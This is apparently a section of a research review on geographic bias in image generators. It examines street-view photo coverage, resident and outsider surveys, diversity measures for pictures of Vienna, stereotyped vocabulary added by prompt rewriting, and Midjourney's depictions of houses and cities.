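Selecting images by how well they match a text prompt can also favor stereotypical ones. *There Is a Digital Art History* (2023) sampled 10,000 Google Street View images at regular intervals across Paris and scored how well each matched "A photo of Paris". The scores varied widely across the city, even though every image showed Paris. A developer who kept only the best-scoring images would therefore tend to discard accurate pictures of the less famous districts.

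Studies of culture in images have found similar weaknesses. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), models edited pictures in five steps, and the average CLIP score rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2, while people's quality ratings fell by 44%. *CulturalFrames* (2025) collected ratings of 3,637 pictures from people in ten countries and found that CLIP consistently did worse than newer measures. The best newer measure correlated at 0.31 with people's ratings of how well a picture fitted its prompt, not far below the correlation of 0.38 between one person's ratings and another's.

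Some evidence supports using CLIP for coarser distinctions. *When Cultures Move* (2026), a study of generated video, compared CLIP's scores with those of a vision-language model. The correlation was between 0.40 and 0.71 for how well the location fitted the culture, but near zero for a video's overall fit to the country. The two models could share errors. Still, CLIP may well be able to distinguish a market from an office district, even if it cannot tell which market a picture should show.

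### Which streets have photographs

Volunteers and organisations upload Mapillary's pictures, and its coverage is very uneven. Randhawa, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *Paved or unpaved?*, matched its images to the world's mapped roads. Coverage averaged 8.9% in urban areas and 2.7% in rural ones, but reached about 70% in some cities, such as Antwerp, Boston and Melbourne. By length, Mapillary covered 4% of Africa's roads, 11% of Europe's and 19% of Oceania's. It covered about 45% of motorways and other trunk roads, but only 2–5% of residential streets.

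Street-view coverage also varies within cities. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord, 2025) mapped coverage in 28 cities. In Dakar, almost all the Mapillary images came from the western part of the city. The bias does not always favour richer districts. In Johannesburg, Mapillary had more images of Soweto than an even spread would give, while Google Street View had fewer.

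GeoFidelity-Bench inherits much of the unevenness in photographic coverage. Tokyo has ten blocks and 12% of the reference photographs, and New York has nine blocks and 10%. Cairo, Cape Town and Nairobi together have six blocks, and no other African city appears. Tan warns that informal settlements and the edges of cities are under-represented. Berlin and Melbourne have only one block each despite about 70% coverage, so coverage is not the only cause. The rules for choosing streets and filtering photographs must also have removed many candidates. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model can depict central, named streets in large cities, but not whether it leaves out villages or suburbs.

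Uneven photo coverage can change a conclusion about stereotypes, as in the case of Nigeria's roads. In GeoDiv, 77% of the generated cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road behind them. Randhawa and colleagues classified 63% of the Nigerian roads with Mapillary images as paved, leaving 37% unpaved. On that evidence, the models show unpaved roads about twice as often as they should.

But Mapillary favours main roads, which are more likely to be paved. Randhawa and colleagues estimate that 77% of Africa's roads are paved, but the African Development Bank figure they quote is about half. If the Nigerian estimate is too high by a similar amount, more than 60% of the country's roads are unpaved, and the models exaggerate much less. Road length is also an imperfect standard for pictures of cars, because traffic concentrates on paved roads. A fairer comparison would use photographs from places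 where Nigerians drive and park, including the residential streets that Mapillary mostly misses.

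## What people say about generated pictures of where they live

Residents know the side streets that Mapillary's contributors rarely photograph, and they can tell when a picture lacks something they see every day. Surveys use that knowledge, but the results depend on who answers and what they are asked to judge.

### Surroundings in 27 countries

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate pictures from two 2022 models, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each person saw 80 pictures, eight each of cities, roads, houses, beaches, parks, kitchens, festivals, weddings, dresses and flags. Half came from prompts like "high definition image of a road", and half from prompts that named the person's own country, like "high definition image of a typical road in Chile".

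People rated how well each picture reflected the roads, houses or other things in their own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). They did not know which model had made each picture. The team discarded the answers of anyone who failed trick questions, such as one that asked about apples and showed mangoes.

| Country | Average rating, no country named | Average rating, country named |
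|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 |
| New Zealand | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| All 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 |

Naming the country in the prompt raised scores everywhere, but by only 0.19 for the United States, compared with 1.60 for Japan. This moved the United States from first place to twelfth. The models could draw things that Japanese people recognised, but mostly did so only when the prompt mentioned Japan. This is another case of loss at the broader scale, this time across the whole world rather than within the United States.

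Houses, cities and roads are the three subjects closest to street scenes. The paper gives a separate average only for houses, and only for DALL·E 2 images whose prompts didn't name a country. People in the United States and Canada rated those houses 3.95 on average, and people in the other 25 countries rated them 2.09. Basu, Babu and Pruthi released the individual ratings, so other researchers could calculate the averages for cities and roads.

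The evidence of bias is the gap between North America and everywhere else. A low average for prompts that don't name a country isn't enough to show bias, because one house can't resemble the houses of 27 countries. If a model drew houses from each country equally often, and each picture scored 3.95 in the country it resembled and 2.09 in the other 26, every country's average would be 2.16. DALL·E 2's houses averaged slightly more than that across the 27 countries.

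Flags probably exaggerate both the gap and the benefit of naming a country. A flag is either right or wrong, and people agreed about flags more than about any other subject. If naming the country raised the score for flags from 1 to 5, that alone would add 0.4 to the average of the ten subjects, more than a third of the total gain of 1.10. And if "a flag" usually produced the Stars and Stripes, Americans would have a lead of up to 0.4 from flags alone.

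Only the prompts that named a country included the word "typical". That word may make a picture more ordinary or more stereotyped, and the survey can't separate its effect from that of the country name.

DALL·E 2 scored 0.59 higher than Stable Diffusion when the prompt named the country, but people also rated its pictures 0.76 higher for realism and said that realism had moderately influenced their other ratings. Part of DALL·E 2's lead may therefore come from its realism rather than from depicting Latvia or Chile more accurately.

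Americans gave the pictures Stable Diffusion generated without a country name in the prompt 4.12 for realism, and Indians gave them 3.85. These were the two highest scores of any country, and the average was 3.09. Either people in these two countries rate more generously, or unfamiliar scenes look less real to everyone else. If they do rate more generously, some of the lead of the United States and India in the main table has nothing to do with geography.

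Basu, Babu and Pruthi found a correlation of 0.64 between a country's population and its score when the prompt named no country, and no correlation with GDP per person (−0.03). Much of the correlation with population comes from the same two countries, India and the United States. Without them, it falls to about 0.4, which is only just distinguishable from zero with 25 countries.

The lack of a link with income is also weak evidence, because the survey reached so few poor countries. The team tried to recruit people in 88 countries through the paid-task websites Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Three people answered from Kenya, two each from Nigeria and Indonesia, and none from Egypt, Ethiopia or Vietnam. Of the 27 countries that remained, 15 are in Europe and only one, South Africa, is in Africa. Basu and colleagues had similar trouble finding residents to check GeoDiv's machine ratings.

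Software would be cheaper than a survey, so the team tested whether software could predict people's ratings. CLIP reliably gave higher scores to pictures whose prompts named a country. But when used to predict which of two pictures people would find more representative, it was right only 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team also tried giving each Stable Diffusion picture the rating of the most similar DALL·E 2 picture. For prompts that named a country, this gave an average squared error of 1.56, which is worse than the 0.83 from predicting a 3 for every picture.

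### Raters from inside and outside a region

Many studies use raters who have never lived in the places they judge. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* shows how their judgments can differ from those of residents. The researchers collected more than 65,000 answers from 20 people in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia. One person from each region looked at each picture.

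The part about places used 6,600 pictures of bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and shopfronts. Of these, 1,800 were real photographs from GeoDE, and two image models generated the rest, some from the object's name alone and some from prompts like "car in Africa". People ticked every region they thought had similar objects, then did the same for the background.

People from a region recognised both objects and backgrounds in real photographs as representative of it more often than outsiders did. The results for generated pictures were mixed, and the researchers looked at examples to see why.

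Residents tended to accept pictures with few distinguishing features, such as plain bags, or cars on streets that could be almost anywhere. Outsiders more often accepted exaggerated pictures. They selected Africa and Southeast Asia for rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure that people from those regions did not recognise, and Europe for saucy pasta and plates of meat and potatoes. The paper gives no single figure for how much more often outsiders did this.

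Comments from 23 of the raters suggest how outsiders judge pictures of a region. One rater in Southeast Asia recognised Europe by whether a place looked "classy or elegant". One in Europe recognised Africa by undeveloped houses and rudimentary tools. Another sometimes looked up pictures of Africa on Google, and so was partly judging whether the generated pictures resembled search results.

Residents in all three regions also used common stereotypes in their comments on the pictures. In each region, they rated pictures from a latent diffusion model labelled LDM 2.1 as the most representative of where they live, although that model most often left out the object in the prompt. A strong regional background seems to have made up for a missing car or cooking pot when residents judged how well a picture represented their region.

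Combining the answers can hide the residents' view. With one rater from each of the three regions, two of the raters are always outsiders. Suppose outsiders accept 70% of a set of stereotyped pictures, residents accept 40%, and all three raters judge independently. A picture would win a majority if both outsiders accepted it (0.49), or if only one outsider and the resident did (0.42 × 0.4 = 0.17). About 66% of the pictures would therefore pass, close to the outsiders' figure. The researchers advise against majority votes and recommend recruiting both residents and outsiders and comparing their answers.

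Comparing residents' judgments with outsiders' could serve as a test for stereotypes. Residents accept real photographs of their region more often than outsiders do, so if outsiders accept a set of generated images more often than residents do, the images probably exaggerate. This test isn't possible with only outside raters. The 30 people who rated 64 cities for Jang and colleagues cannot have lived in most of those cities, so their ratings reflect how well DALL·E 2 matched the cities' reputations at least as much as how well it matched the actual streets.

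CLIP seems to have the same weakness as the outsiders. When the researchers used it to score how well pictures matched a region's name, generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia could score 2 to 5 points higher than those of Europe or real photographs, even though the generated pictures were more stereotyped.

The regions in this study are very large. The African raters lived in Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and someone in Cairo may know little more about a street in Lagos than someone in Rome does. Each picture also had one rater per region, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in ratings of a particular picture was between regions or just between two individuals. Both problems probably make residents and outsiders look more alike than they are, since many of the "residents" are outsiders to the scene.

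### Blacksburg and three larger cities

In a 2026 article in the journal *Technology in Society*, the geographer Junghwan Kim and colleagues tested DALL·E 2 on Washington, D.C., and three places in Virginia: Richmond, Virginia Beach and Blacksburg, a college town of about 44,000 people. According to Virginia Tech, Kim's university, 129 participants rated how realistic the pictures looked and how well they captured each place's identity.

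The team organised the pictures using a scheme from *The Image of the City*, a 1960 book by the American planner Kevin Lynch. Lynch wanted to know what makes a city easy to picture in the mind, a quality he called "imageability". He studied it with field surveys, interviews and sketch maps from small groups of people in a few neighbourhoods, as *Urban Visual Intelligence* (2023) recounts. He concluded that people's mental maps consist of five kinds of element:

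- Paths are the routes people move along, such as streets and footpaths.
- Edges are boundaries, such as a shoreline, a railway or a wall.
- Districts are areas with a common character.
- Nodes are points where people meet or change direction, such as squares and major junctions.
- Landmarks are objects that people use to find their way, such as a tower or an unusual building.

ScienceBlog's *Small Towns Are Vanishing From AI’s Imagination* reports that the team combined the ratings for realism and identity into a score from 2 to 10. Blacksburg's landmarks averaged 5.0, and those of the three larger cities averaged 7.07, a statistically significant difference. If each rating ran from 1 to 5, the averages per rating were 2.5 and about 3.5. The difference largely disappeared for paths, edges, districts and nodes.

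The advantage of larger cities comes mainly from landmarks, so it is narrower than the university's summary suggests in calling pictures of larger places "consistently better". DALL·E 2 got Blacksburg's low mountains and green spaces roughly right, but it drew buildings that match nothing in the town and what looks like a nonexistent lake. None of the university buildings had Hokie Stone, the local dolomite that covers much of the real campus. The pictures of Washington also had errors, including a wrong traffic light, but people could still recognise the city.

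The model could have earned similar scores on the other four elements without drawing Blacksburg's streets correctly. Residents may accept a generic street with some trees and low hills because it could be in Blacksburg, as raters in the three-region study accepted plain streets. A landmark gives them something definite to check. Tan's comparison with photographs is consistent with this, since models kept the general look of a city but lost what distinguishes one street from another.

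People who had lived in Blacksburg for five years or more gave significantly lower ratings than newer residents. Kim's explanation is that long-term residents know the town better and notice more mistakes. This fits the evidence, but the two groups probably differ in other ways too. Many newcomers to a college town are students, who may be less attached to the place or more used to generated pictures.

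If knowledge does make people harsher, it could also explain part of Blacksburg's low score. ScienceBlog notes that the sample was young and largely male, and that most participants came through Virginia Tech. They probably know the Blacksburg campus better than Richmond or Washington. If so, they were judging Blacksburg as residents and the larger cities partly as visitors, who may be satisfied with a recognisable monument. A fairer comparison would have people rate only where they live, and match them by how long they have lived there.

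The study also includes only one small town, so it can't separate the effect of size from Blacksburg's other traits. Kim told WHRO (*AI may have limitations when illustrating smaller, rural cities*, 2026) that the model did worse for low-density, rural and low-income areas. Testing that would take many towns, including small rich ones and large poor ones. The state capitals that FLUX and Stable Diffusion drew as foreign towns support the idea that small places are at risk of being drawn wrongly, but an ambiguous name was often part of the cause. DALL·E 2 was four years old when the article appeared, so newer models may draw Hokie Stone better.

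*Computing the Image of the City* (2012) notes later findings that people remember some landmarks for their personal, historical or cultural meaning and not for how they look. A resident might notice that a generated picture lacks an unremarkable diner that no visitor would think to draw. A survey can reveal such gaps if it asks people what is missing, but a low rating on a scale from 1 to 5 shows only that something is wrong.

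### Average ratings can favour a narrow set

None of these surveys measured how varied a model's pictures of a place are. When people rate pictures one at a time, showing only one kind of scene can even raise a model's average rating.

In an invented country, 60% of people live in suburbs, 20% in villages and 20% in city centres. Each resident gives a picture 5 if it shows their own kind of place and 1 if it doesn't. If pᵢ is the share of residents who live in type i and qᵢ is the share of pictures that show it, the average rating is

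average = 1 + 4 Σ pᵢqᵢ

| Image set | Average rating | Residents whose kind of place appears |
|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the country | 2.76 | 100% |
| Suburbs only | 3.40 | 60% |

The narrow set scores higher because every suburban picture pleases 60% of the raters. Real residents are less strict, but the narrow set would still score higher as long as people rate their own kind of place above the others. Using such ratings to choose between models, or to train one, would favour the country's most common scene.

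The formula also gives more varied countries lower ratings, even when the images are accurate. An image set that matches a country exactly gets an average rating of 1 + 4/N, where N is the order-2 effective number of types in the country. That average is 3 for a country with two equally common types and 2 for a country with four equally common types. Basu, Babu and Pruthi asked about "your surroundings", so some of the differences between their countries' ratings may reflect how varied each country is rather than how accurately the models depicted it.

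The scores depend just as much on who answers. People who do paid tasks online, often in English, are more likely than others in their country to live in a city and have a degree. In the invented country, only a fifth of the population lives in city centres. If 60% of the survey sample came from city centres and 20% each from suburbs and villages, a set of pictures showing only city centres would score 3.40 and appear to be the best. This could partly explain India's high score when the prompt didn't name a country, since its online workers are unlikely to resemble its largely rural population.

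Researchers could reduce the problem by recruiting people from different kinds of places in proportion to the population, then reporting each group's ratings separately. They could also show each resident a set of pictures large enough to include different kinds of places, and ask whether any looks like their own surroundings. If the pictures follow the real shares, a set of 20 would include at least one village 99% of the time, but a set of two would do so only 36% of the time. In the 27-country survey, each model made two pictures for each subject and country.

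In *Virtual Urbanism*, Glinskaya (2026) used Stable Diffusion with small add-on models to make moving street scenes of nine areas of Tokyo, and people identified the areas about 81% of the time. This is good evidence that a generated scene can capture what sets a neighbourhood apart. It doesn't show that the scenes capture a neighbourhood's variety, because clichés are often the easiest things to recognise, and people would do at least as well with a set that repeated one unmistakable corner 150 times.

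People can judge variety more directly by comparing pictures. In another part of the three-region study, raters saw a reference picture and chose which of two others showed a more similar object. They agreed least when the reference was a photograph and both other pictures came from one image model. The researchers suspect that this model's pictures were too alike to tell apart. For streets, a survey could show people random pairs of generated scenes and random pairs of photographs from the same country, and ask which pair looks more alike. The raters would not need to know the country, although the answer would still depend on where the photographs came from.

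## Tests of commercial image generators

Most measurements so far come from open models, which let researchers download a model, keep one version of it and choose every setting. Customers of a commercial generator send a prompt to a company's servers and receive a picture, and the company controls everything in between.

### What the company controls

A provider can change its model without telling anyone. In August 2026, TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’* described complaints on Reddit that Google's Nano Banana 2 had got worse, although Google had announced no update since February. The writer doubted that the model had really got worse. People who see a few pictures each can easily mistake chance for a change, but a researcher who repeats an old study and gets a new result also can't be sure whether the model has changed. Using a dated version reduces this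 uncertainty. Liu and colleagues recorded that they used the 16 December 2025 version of GPT Image 1.5, so others can request the same one for as long as OpenAI offers it.

Many products also have a house style. Midjourney makes pictures more attractive and artistic by default, so a street could look old or dramatic whatever country the prompt names. *Virtual Imaginative Geographies* (2025), a study of landscapes in Midjourney, used a "raw" mode that reduces the automatic beautification and set the strength of the artistic styling to zero.

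Urman and colleagues note that in products where a language model rewrites the prompt, users typically can't turn this off. Developers using the programming interface can often read the rewritten prompt, but people using the website can't. The team had planned to test xAI's generator too, but dropped it when the company stopped giving access to the rewritten prompts.

### Thirty pictures of Vienna

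Liu and colleagues sent the request "Generate an image of Vienna" 30 times to each of five OpenAI image models, in separate sessions and with default settings. They also sent it 30 times to GPT-4o, a language model that rewrites the request and passes it to GPT Image 1 or the smaller GPT Image 1 Mini. They then identified the main landmark in each picture by eye, with help from Google's image search. If a picture had several landmarks, they chose the one in the foreground.

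St. Stephen's Cathedral, in the centre of the old city, was the most common landmark in every system's pictures. It was the main landmark in 29 of the 30 pictures from GPT Image 1, and the other showed Karlskirche, a baroque church.

The effective number of order 2 has a simple interpretation here. It is 1 divided by the chance that two pictures, picked at random with repeats allowed, show the same landmark:

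D = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

For GPT Image 1, the chance that two images drawn at random with replacement show the same landmark is (29/30)² + (1/30)² = 0.936. The inverse is about 1.07, barely above the value of 1 for a set with a single landmark.

The table shows the same calculation for all six systems. It uses the landmarks that Liu and colleagues listed for each session and excludes pictures with no identifiable Vienna landmark. The last column accounts for how similar the landmarks are.

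| System | Pictures with St. Stephen's as main landmark | Pictures with no identifiable Vienna landmark | Effective number | Effective number, weighted for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | 14 | 10 | 1.90 | 1.61 |
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | 22 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| GPT Image 1 (2025) | 29 | 0 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| GPT Image 1 Mini (2025) | 19 | 0 | 2.09 | 1.64 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (December 2025) | 18 | 0 | 2.41 | 1.84 |
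| GPT-4o with GPT Image 1 or Mini | 21 | 0 | 1.96 | 1.64 |

With 30 pictures per system, only GPT Image 1 clearly differs from the others. Its true rate for the cathedral is probably at least 83%, while GPT Image 1.5's could be from 41% to 77%. That range includes the observed rates for GPT Image 1 Mini, GPT-4o and DALL·E 3, so the order of these four could easily change in a second run.

The request didn't mention a street, and a person asked for one picture of Vienna might well choose the cathedral too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people commonly associate a city with its central landmarks. The experiment shows how strongly the models link Vienna with one building, but the same models might draw ordinary tram stops and blocks of flats if asked for "a residential street in Vienna".

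### Allowing for similar landmarks

The plain effective number treats a cathedral and a church as being just as different as a cathedral and a river. Liu and colleagues therefore also used a version that Leinster and Cobbold proposed for ecology in 2012. At order 2, it is

D = 1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ zᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the similarity of landmarks i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same landmark). If different landmarks have no similarity, the formula gives the plain effective number. Any similarity between different landmarks increases the sum in the denominator and lowers the result, so the weighted number never exceeds the plain one. One sentence in the paper reverses this relationship, but the paper's results follow the correct rule.

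The similarities come from Wikidata, a public database that links each thing to broader categories. St. Stephen's is a Catholic cathedral, which is a kind of church building, and Karlskirche is a church building, so three links connect them. Their similarity is 1 divided by one plus the number of links, or 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. For GPT Image 1, this similarity adds 2 × 0.25 × (29/30) × (1/30) = 0.016 to the sum, which lowers the effective number from 1.07 to 1.05.

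Database categories are a crude guide to how places look. Schönbrunn and the Belvedere are both baroque palaces with formal gardens, but their similarity score is 0.20, the same as for the cathedral and the Danube. Since nearly every pair scores 0.20, the weighting lowers all the varied sets by a similar proportion and hardly changes their order.

At higher orders, Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that the oldest model, DALL·E 2, has the highest plain effective number, while the newest, GPT Image 1.5, has the highest weighted one. The likely reason is the ten DALL·E 2 pictures without an identifiable Vienna landmark. Counting them as one more kind of landmark would raise the model's plain effective number from 1.90 to 2.90, above GPT Image 1.5's 2.41. The weighted number can't include them because they have no Wikidata entry.

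Those ten pictures are weak evidence that DALL·E 2 is varied. Some were mosaics of small pictures, two were just garbled lettering such as "VIEEN", and others showed Milan Cathedral, Brussels Town Hall or Ulm Minster. Without the ten, the newest model scores highest on both measures. The Vienna results therefore don't show the steady loss of variety that Basu and colleagues found in open models, although GPT Image 1 produced much less varied pictures than the two OpenAI models before it.

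### Did the image models narrow the prompts?

Liu and colleagues also recorded the first landmark named in each rewritten prompt, and found that the prompts were more varied than the pictures. Excluding prompts that name no landmark, the effective number at order 2 is 2.28 for GPT-4o's prompts and 1.96 for its pictures, compared with 1.81 and 1.46 for DALL·E 3. The image models may therefore discard some of the variety that the rewriting provides.

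Nearly all of the difference comes from the Danube. The river is the first landmark in 6 of GPT-4o's prompts and 7 of DALL·E 3's, but it is never the main landmark in a picture. A prompt can mention the Danube first and then describe the cathedral, which fills the foreground of the picture. Without the Danube prompts, the prompts' effective number falls to 1.59 for GPT-4o and 1.11 for DALL·E 3, making both sets of prompts less varied than the pictures. A fairer comparison would list every landmark in each prompt and each picture.

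Matching each prompt with its own picture suggests that DALL·E 3's rewritten text affects the result. The cathedral featured in 16 of 18 pictures when the prompt named it first, but in only 2 of 7 when the prompt named the Danube first. However, all four pictures from prompts that named no landmark also showed the cathedral. Unless those prompts described it without naming it, the image model added it without being prompted to.

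With GPT-4o, rewriting may even have increased variety. GPT Image 1 drew the cathedral 29 times out of 30 on its own, and the system with GPT-4o drew it 21 times. However, Liu and colleagues don't know which sessions used GPT Image 1 and which Mini, and Mini drew the cathedral only 19 times on its own.

The combined system also made mistakes that don't show up in a count of landmarks. In one session, GPT-4o's prompt included both the cathedral and the Vienna State Opera. The picture shows the opera house behind the cathedral, a view that doesn't exist.

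### What rewriting adds to a prompt

Urman and colleagues tested rewriting on a much larger scale. They wrote 280 short descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room", on 14 topics, including housing, transport and public spaces. They gave each description to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 once in English with no place named, and once for each of 31 pairings of a language with a country or region, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. They collected the results between January 2025 and April 2026.

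They first measured how much adding a place name changes the rewritten prompt. A language model turned each rewritten prompt into an embedding, and the score is 1 minus the similarity between the versions with and without a place. The United States had the lowest average score in every system, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland had the highest, up to 0.47. So when the user names no place, the rewritten prompt is close to the one for the United States. Part of the gap may come from language, because the prompts with no place and the American prompts were both in English, while the Finnish ones were not.

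A second score measures whether a country's prompts gain the same few words whatever the subject. It averages the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the country and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Finnish prompts scored highest, at up to 0.55. Only 15–22% of the vocabulary added to them was distinctive, but 77–96% of the prompts contained at least one of the top ten words.

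That last figure can be high even if each word appears in only a minority of prompts. If each of ten words appeared independently in a fifth of the prompts, 89% of the prompts would contain at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The words themselves are better evidence of stereotyping. The systems added "alps", "chalet" and "fondue" for Switzerland, "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt, "desert" and "palm" for Saudi Arabia, and "sombrero" and "cactus" for Mexico. For Finland, they added "snow", "pine" and "birch" even to prompts about advertising or politics.

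Urman and colleagues tested whether these words change the pictures by giving the original and rewritten prompts to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, two open models that don't rewrite prompts. They used the English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and the rewritten versions came from GPT-Image-1.5's system. A vision-language model described every picture, and the team compared the words in the descriptions.

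With the rewritten prompts, average scores for repeated national vocabulary rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2-dev. The British pictures changed most. "Cobblestone" and "pub" became distinctive of the United Kingdom only with these prompts, as did "outback" and "kangaroo" for Australia. India was a partial exception because the image models already drew dhotis and bindis from the original prompts, though the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

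Comparing original and rewritten prompts on the same image model provides the best evidence that rewriting itself can create stereotypes, because only the text changed. The result may not apply to other versions of the service, since GPT-Image-1.5's rewriting came from a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, and other versions may use a larger one that rewrites prompts differently. The rewritten prompts were also more detailed than the originals, and detail alone could change the pictures. A third set of prompts, equally detailed but describing light, camera angle and weather instead of national features, would separate the effect of added detail from the effect of national features.

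The level of detail in a prompt seems to affect how varied the pictures are. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) tested several open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image, and found that their pictures became much less varied as prompts became more complex. But this finding applies to repeated runs of the same prompt. A product may write a new prompt each time, and the differences between those prompts add variety, just as differences between states add to the variance of pooled American pictures.

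Rewriting a short prompt can increase or reduce the variety of the pictures, depending partly on how much the rewritten prompts differ. For example, the pictures from a short prompt might have a total variance of 10, and those from any one rewritten prompt a variance of 4. If the rewritten prompts describe very different streets, the variance between them might be 8, for a total of 12. If they all describe the same cathedral, it might be 1, for a total of 5. *DiverseVAR* (2025) found that variety increased modestly when a language model rewrote prompts for an open model called Infinity, and noted that very specific prompts leave less room for such an increase.

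The Vienna study has only one picture per rewritten prompt, so it can't separate the variance between prompts from the variance among pictures made from the same prompt. Researchers could measure both for a commercial system by collecting 30 rewritten prompts for a city and making ten pictures from each. They would need an image model that accepts the text unchanged, as in the experiment by Urman and colleagues.

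### Houses and streets in Midjourney, 2023

In 2023, the news organisation Rest of World published a test of Midjourney. Its journalists chose five subjects and six countries (China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States) and used English prompts to generate 100 pictures for each combination, or 3,000 in all. The house prompts named the country, as in "a house in Mexico", but the street prompts named only the capital city.

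| Country | Houses | Streets in the capital |
|---|---|---|
| China | not described | red paper lanterns in almost all pictures |
| India | some looked like Hindu temples | visible air pollution and rubbish were common |
| Indonesia | mostly steep A-frames among palm trees | often skyscrapers in the background |
| Mexico | blocky and painted bright yellow, blue or coral | not described |
| Nigeria | mostly run-down, with peeling paint or broken materials | not described |
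| United States | gothic timber houses that looked haunted | not described |

One picture of New Delhi appeared to show a riot, with fire and smoke in the street. A few houses in the collection were physically impossible.

The American houses were as unlike those in an ordinary suburb as the Indonesian houses were unlike those on an ordinary street in Java. The Nigerian images stand out because their stereotype also misrepresents the average house there. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew similar run-down Nigerian houses in the test by Basu and colleagues, so the problem was not limited to Midjourney.

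Some of the narrowing may come from the generator's default style. Haunted timber houses and buildings that defy physics look more like fantasy illustration than views of American housing, and the prompts didn't ask for photographs. Repeating the test with the styling turned off would show how much of the pattern remains.

The street results cannot show whether variety is lost at a scale broader than the city. A prompt for Beijing should produce images of Beijing, so the absence of Chinese villages is not a fault. The lanterns do show a lack of variety within the city, since most Beijing streets don't have them. Delhi's air pollution is real and often severe, so judging the Delhi images would require photographs from different seasons and districts.

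The article gives exact counts for people and food, such as 84 plates of American food with a flag, but mostly uses words like "most" or "often" for houses and streets. Rest of World offered access to the full collection on GitHub, according to *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, an award page that summarises the project. Other researchers could therefore sort the 600 houses and 600 streets by type and calculate effective numbers for them.

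### City neighbourhoods in Midjourney V6.1

*Virtual Imaginative Geographies* tested a later version, Midjourney V6.1, mainly on natural landscapes but also on towns and cities. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract keywords from descriptions in the Global Ecosystem Typology, a classification of the world's ecosystems that includes a category for urban and industrial areas. They combined the keywords into prompts, some with a place name and some without, and kept the first four pictures Midjourney returned for each prompt.

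Generated images of Beirut neighbourhoods showed French-style buildings overlooking the sea, and those of Cape Town showed Table Mountain in the background. The generators relied on minarets to depict Cairo. Urban areas in Japan and China appeared as dense settlements with zinc roofs, while those in North America looked modern. Prompts for South Asian artificial shorelines, a category that covers built waterfronts, produced images of slums, traditional boats and decaying buildings. Industrial areas in North America had greenery, while those in India and Brazil had crowded chimneys and run-down housing around them.

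The researchers turned off as much of Midjourney's house style as it allows, so that style is a less likely explanation here than for the 2023 pictures. They judged the pictures of Riyadh and Tehran to be close to reality, which also counts against a simple division between Western and other cities.

Four pictures are too few to establish a stereotype. If all four show Table Mountain, it could still appear in as few as 40% of the images the model would produce. If none shows an ordinary suburb, such suburbs could still appear in as many as 60%. The prompts also asked for a wide shot, which favours mountains and coastlines over street-level detail. Table Mountain is also visible from much of Cape Town.

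The ecosystem classification the researchers used as a reference describes what urban areas have in common, so it can't show whether a picture resembles a particular city, such as Beirut. The researchers judged that themselves and acknowledge that their judgment was subjective.

More detailed prompts gave more accurate landscapes but didn't remove the stereotypes. For example, images of pastures in Africa and Asia still showed European breeds of cattle. This suggests that adding detail to a prompt corrects mainly the features described, and that the place name still determines much of the rest.

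### Two pictures of Rio and two of New York

A few words in a prompt can also change how a generator draws a neighbourhood within one city. In *AI tools are rapidly changing how we imagine the urban environment*, an opinion piece for the design magazine Dezeen, Duarte and Fajardo asked Midjourney for modernist social housing in Rio de Janeiro. Their long prompt mentioned families, children playing and trees, and included the terms "clean" and "high quality". The picture showed ageing but well-kept blocks covered in greenery, with a child playing in front.

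They then added the words "favela nearby". A favela is an informal settlement, often without basic public services. The new picture showed a dirty, derelict apartment building in cramped and dingy surroundings.

For New York, the researchers asked for a street in a residential area and added either "black community" or "white community" to the prompt. The "white community" picture had pavement in better condition and buildings with cornices and other details, while the "black community" picture had very plain buildings and shopfronts crowded with advertisements.

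Duarte and Fajardo conclude that the model reproduces social stigma. They may well be right, but one pair of pictures is very weak evidence, because two runs of the same prompt also differ. Suppose Midjourney drew a derelict building half the time with either Rio prompt, so that the added words had no effect. A quarter of the time, one run of each prompt would still give a well-kept building without "favela" and a derelict one with it.

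The choice of pictures could make this much more likely. Midjourney returned four pictures for each prompt in the landscape study, and Duarte and Fajardo don't explain how they chose theirs. If they could pick one from each group of four, they would find a matching pair 88% of the time, even if the wording of the prompts made no difference. One group would have a 94% chance of containing at least one well-kept building, and the other would have the same chance of containing at least one derelict building.

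Thirty pictures per prompt would be enough to detect a large effect. If 24 of the 30 buildings were derelict with "favela nearby" and 8 of the 30 without it, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand experiments. The researchers should also try harmless additions, such as "park nearby" or "hospital nearby", to check that the change comes from the word "favela" and not from any extra words. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which picture should judge whether each building is derelict.

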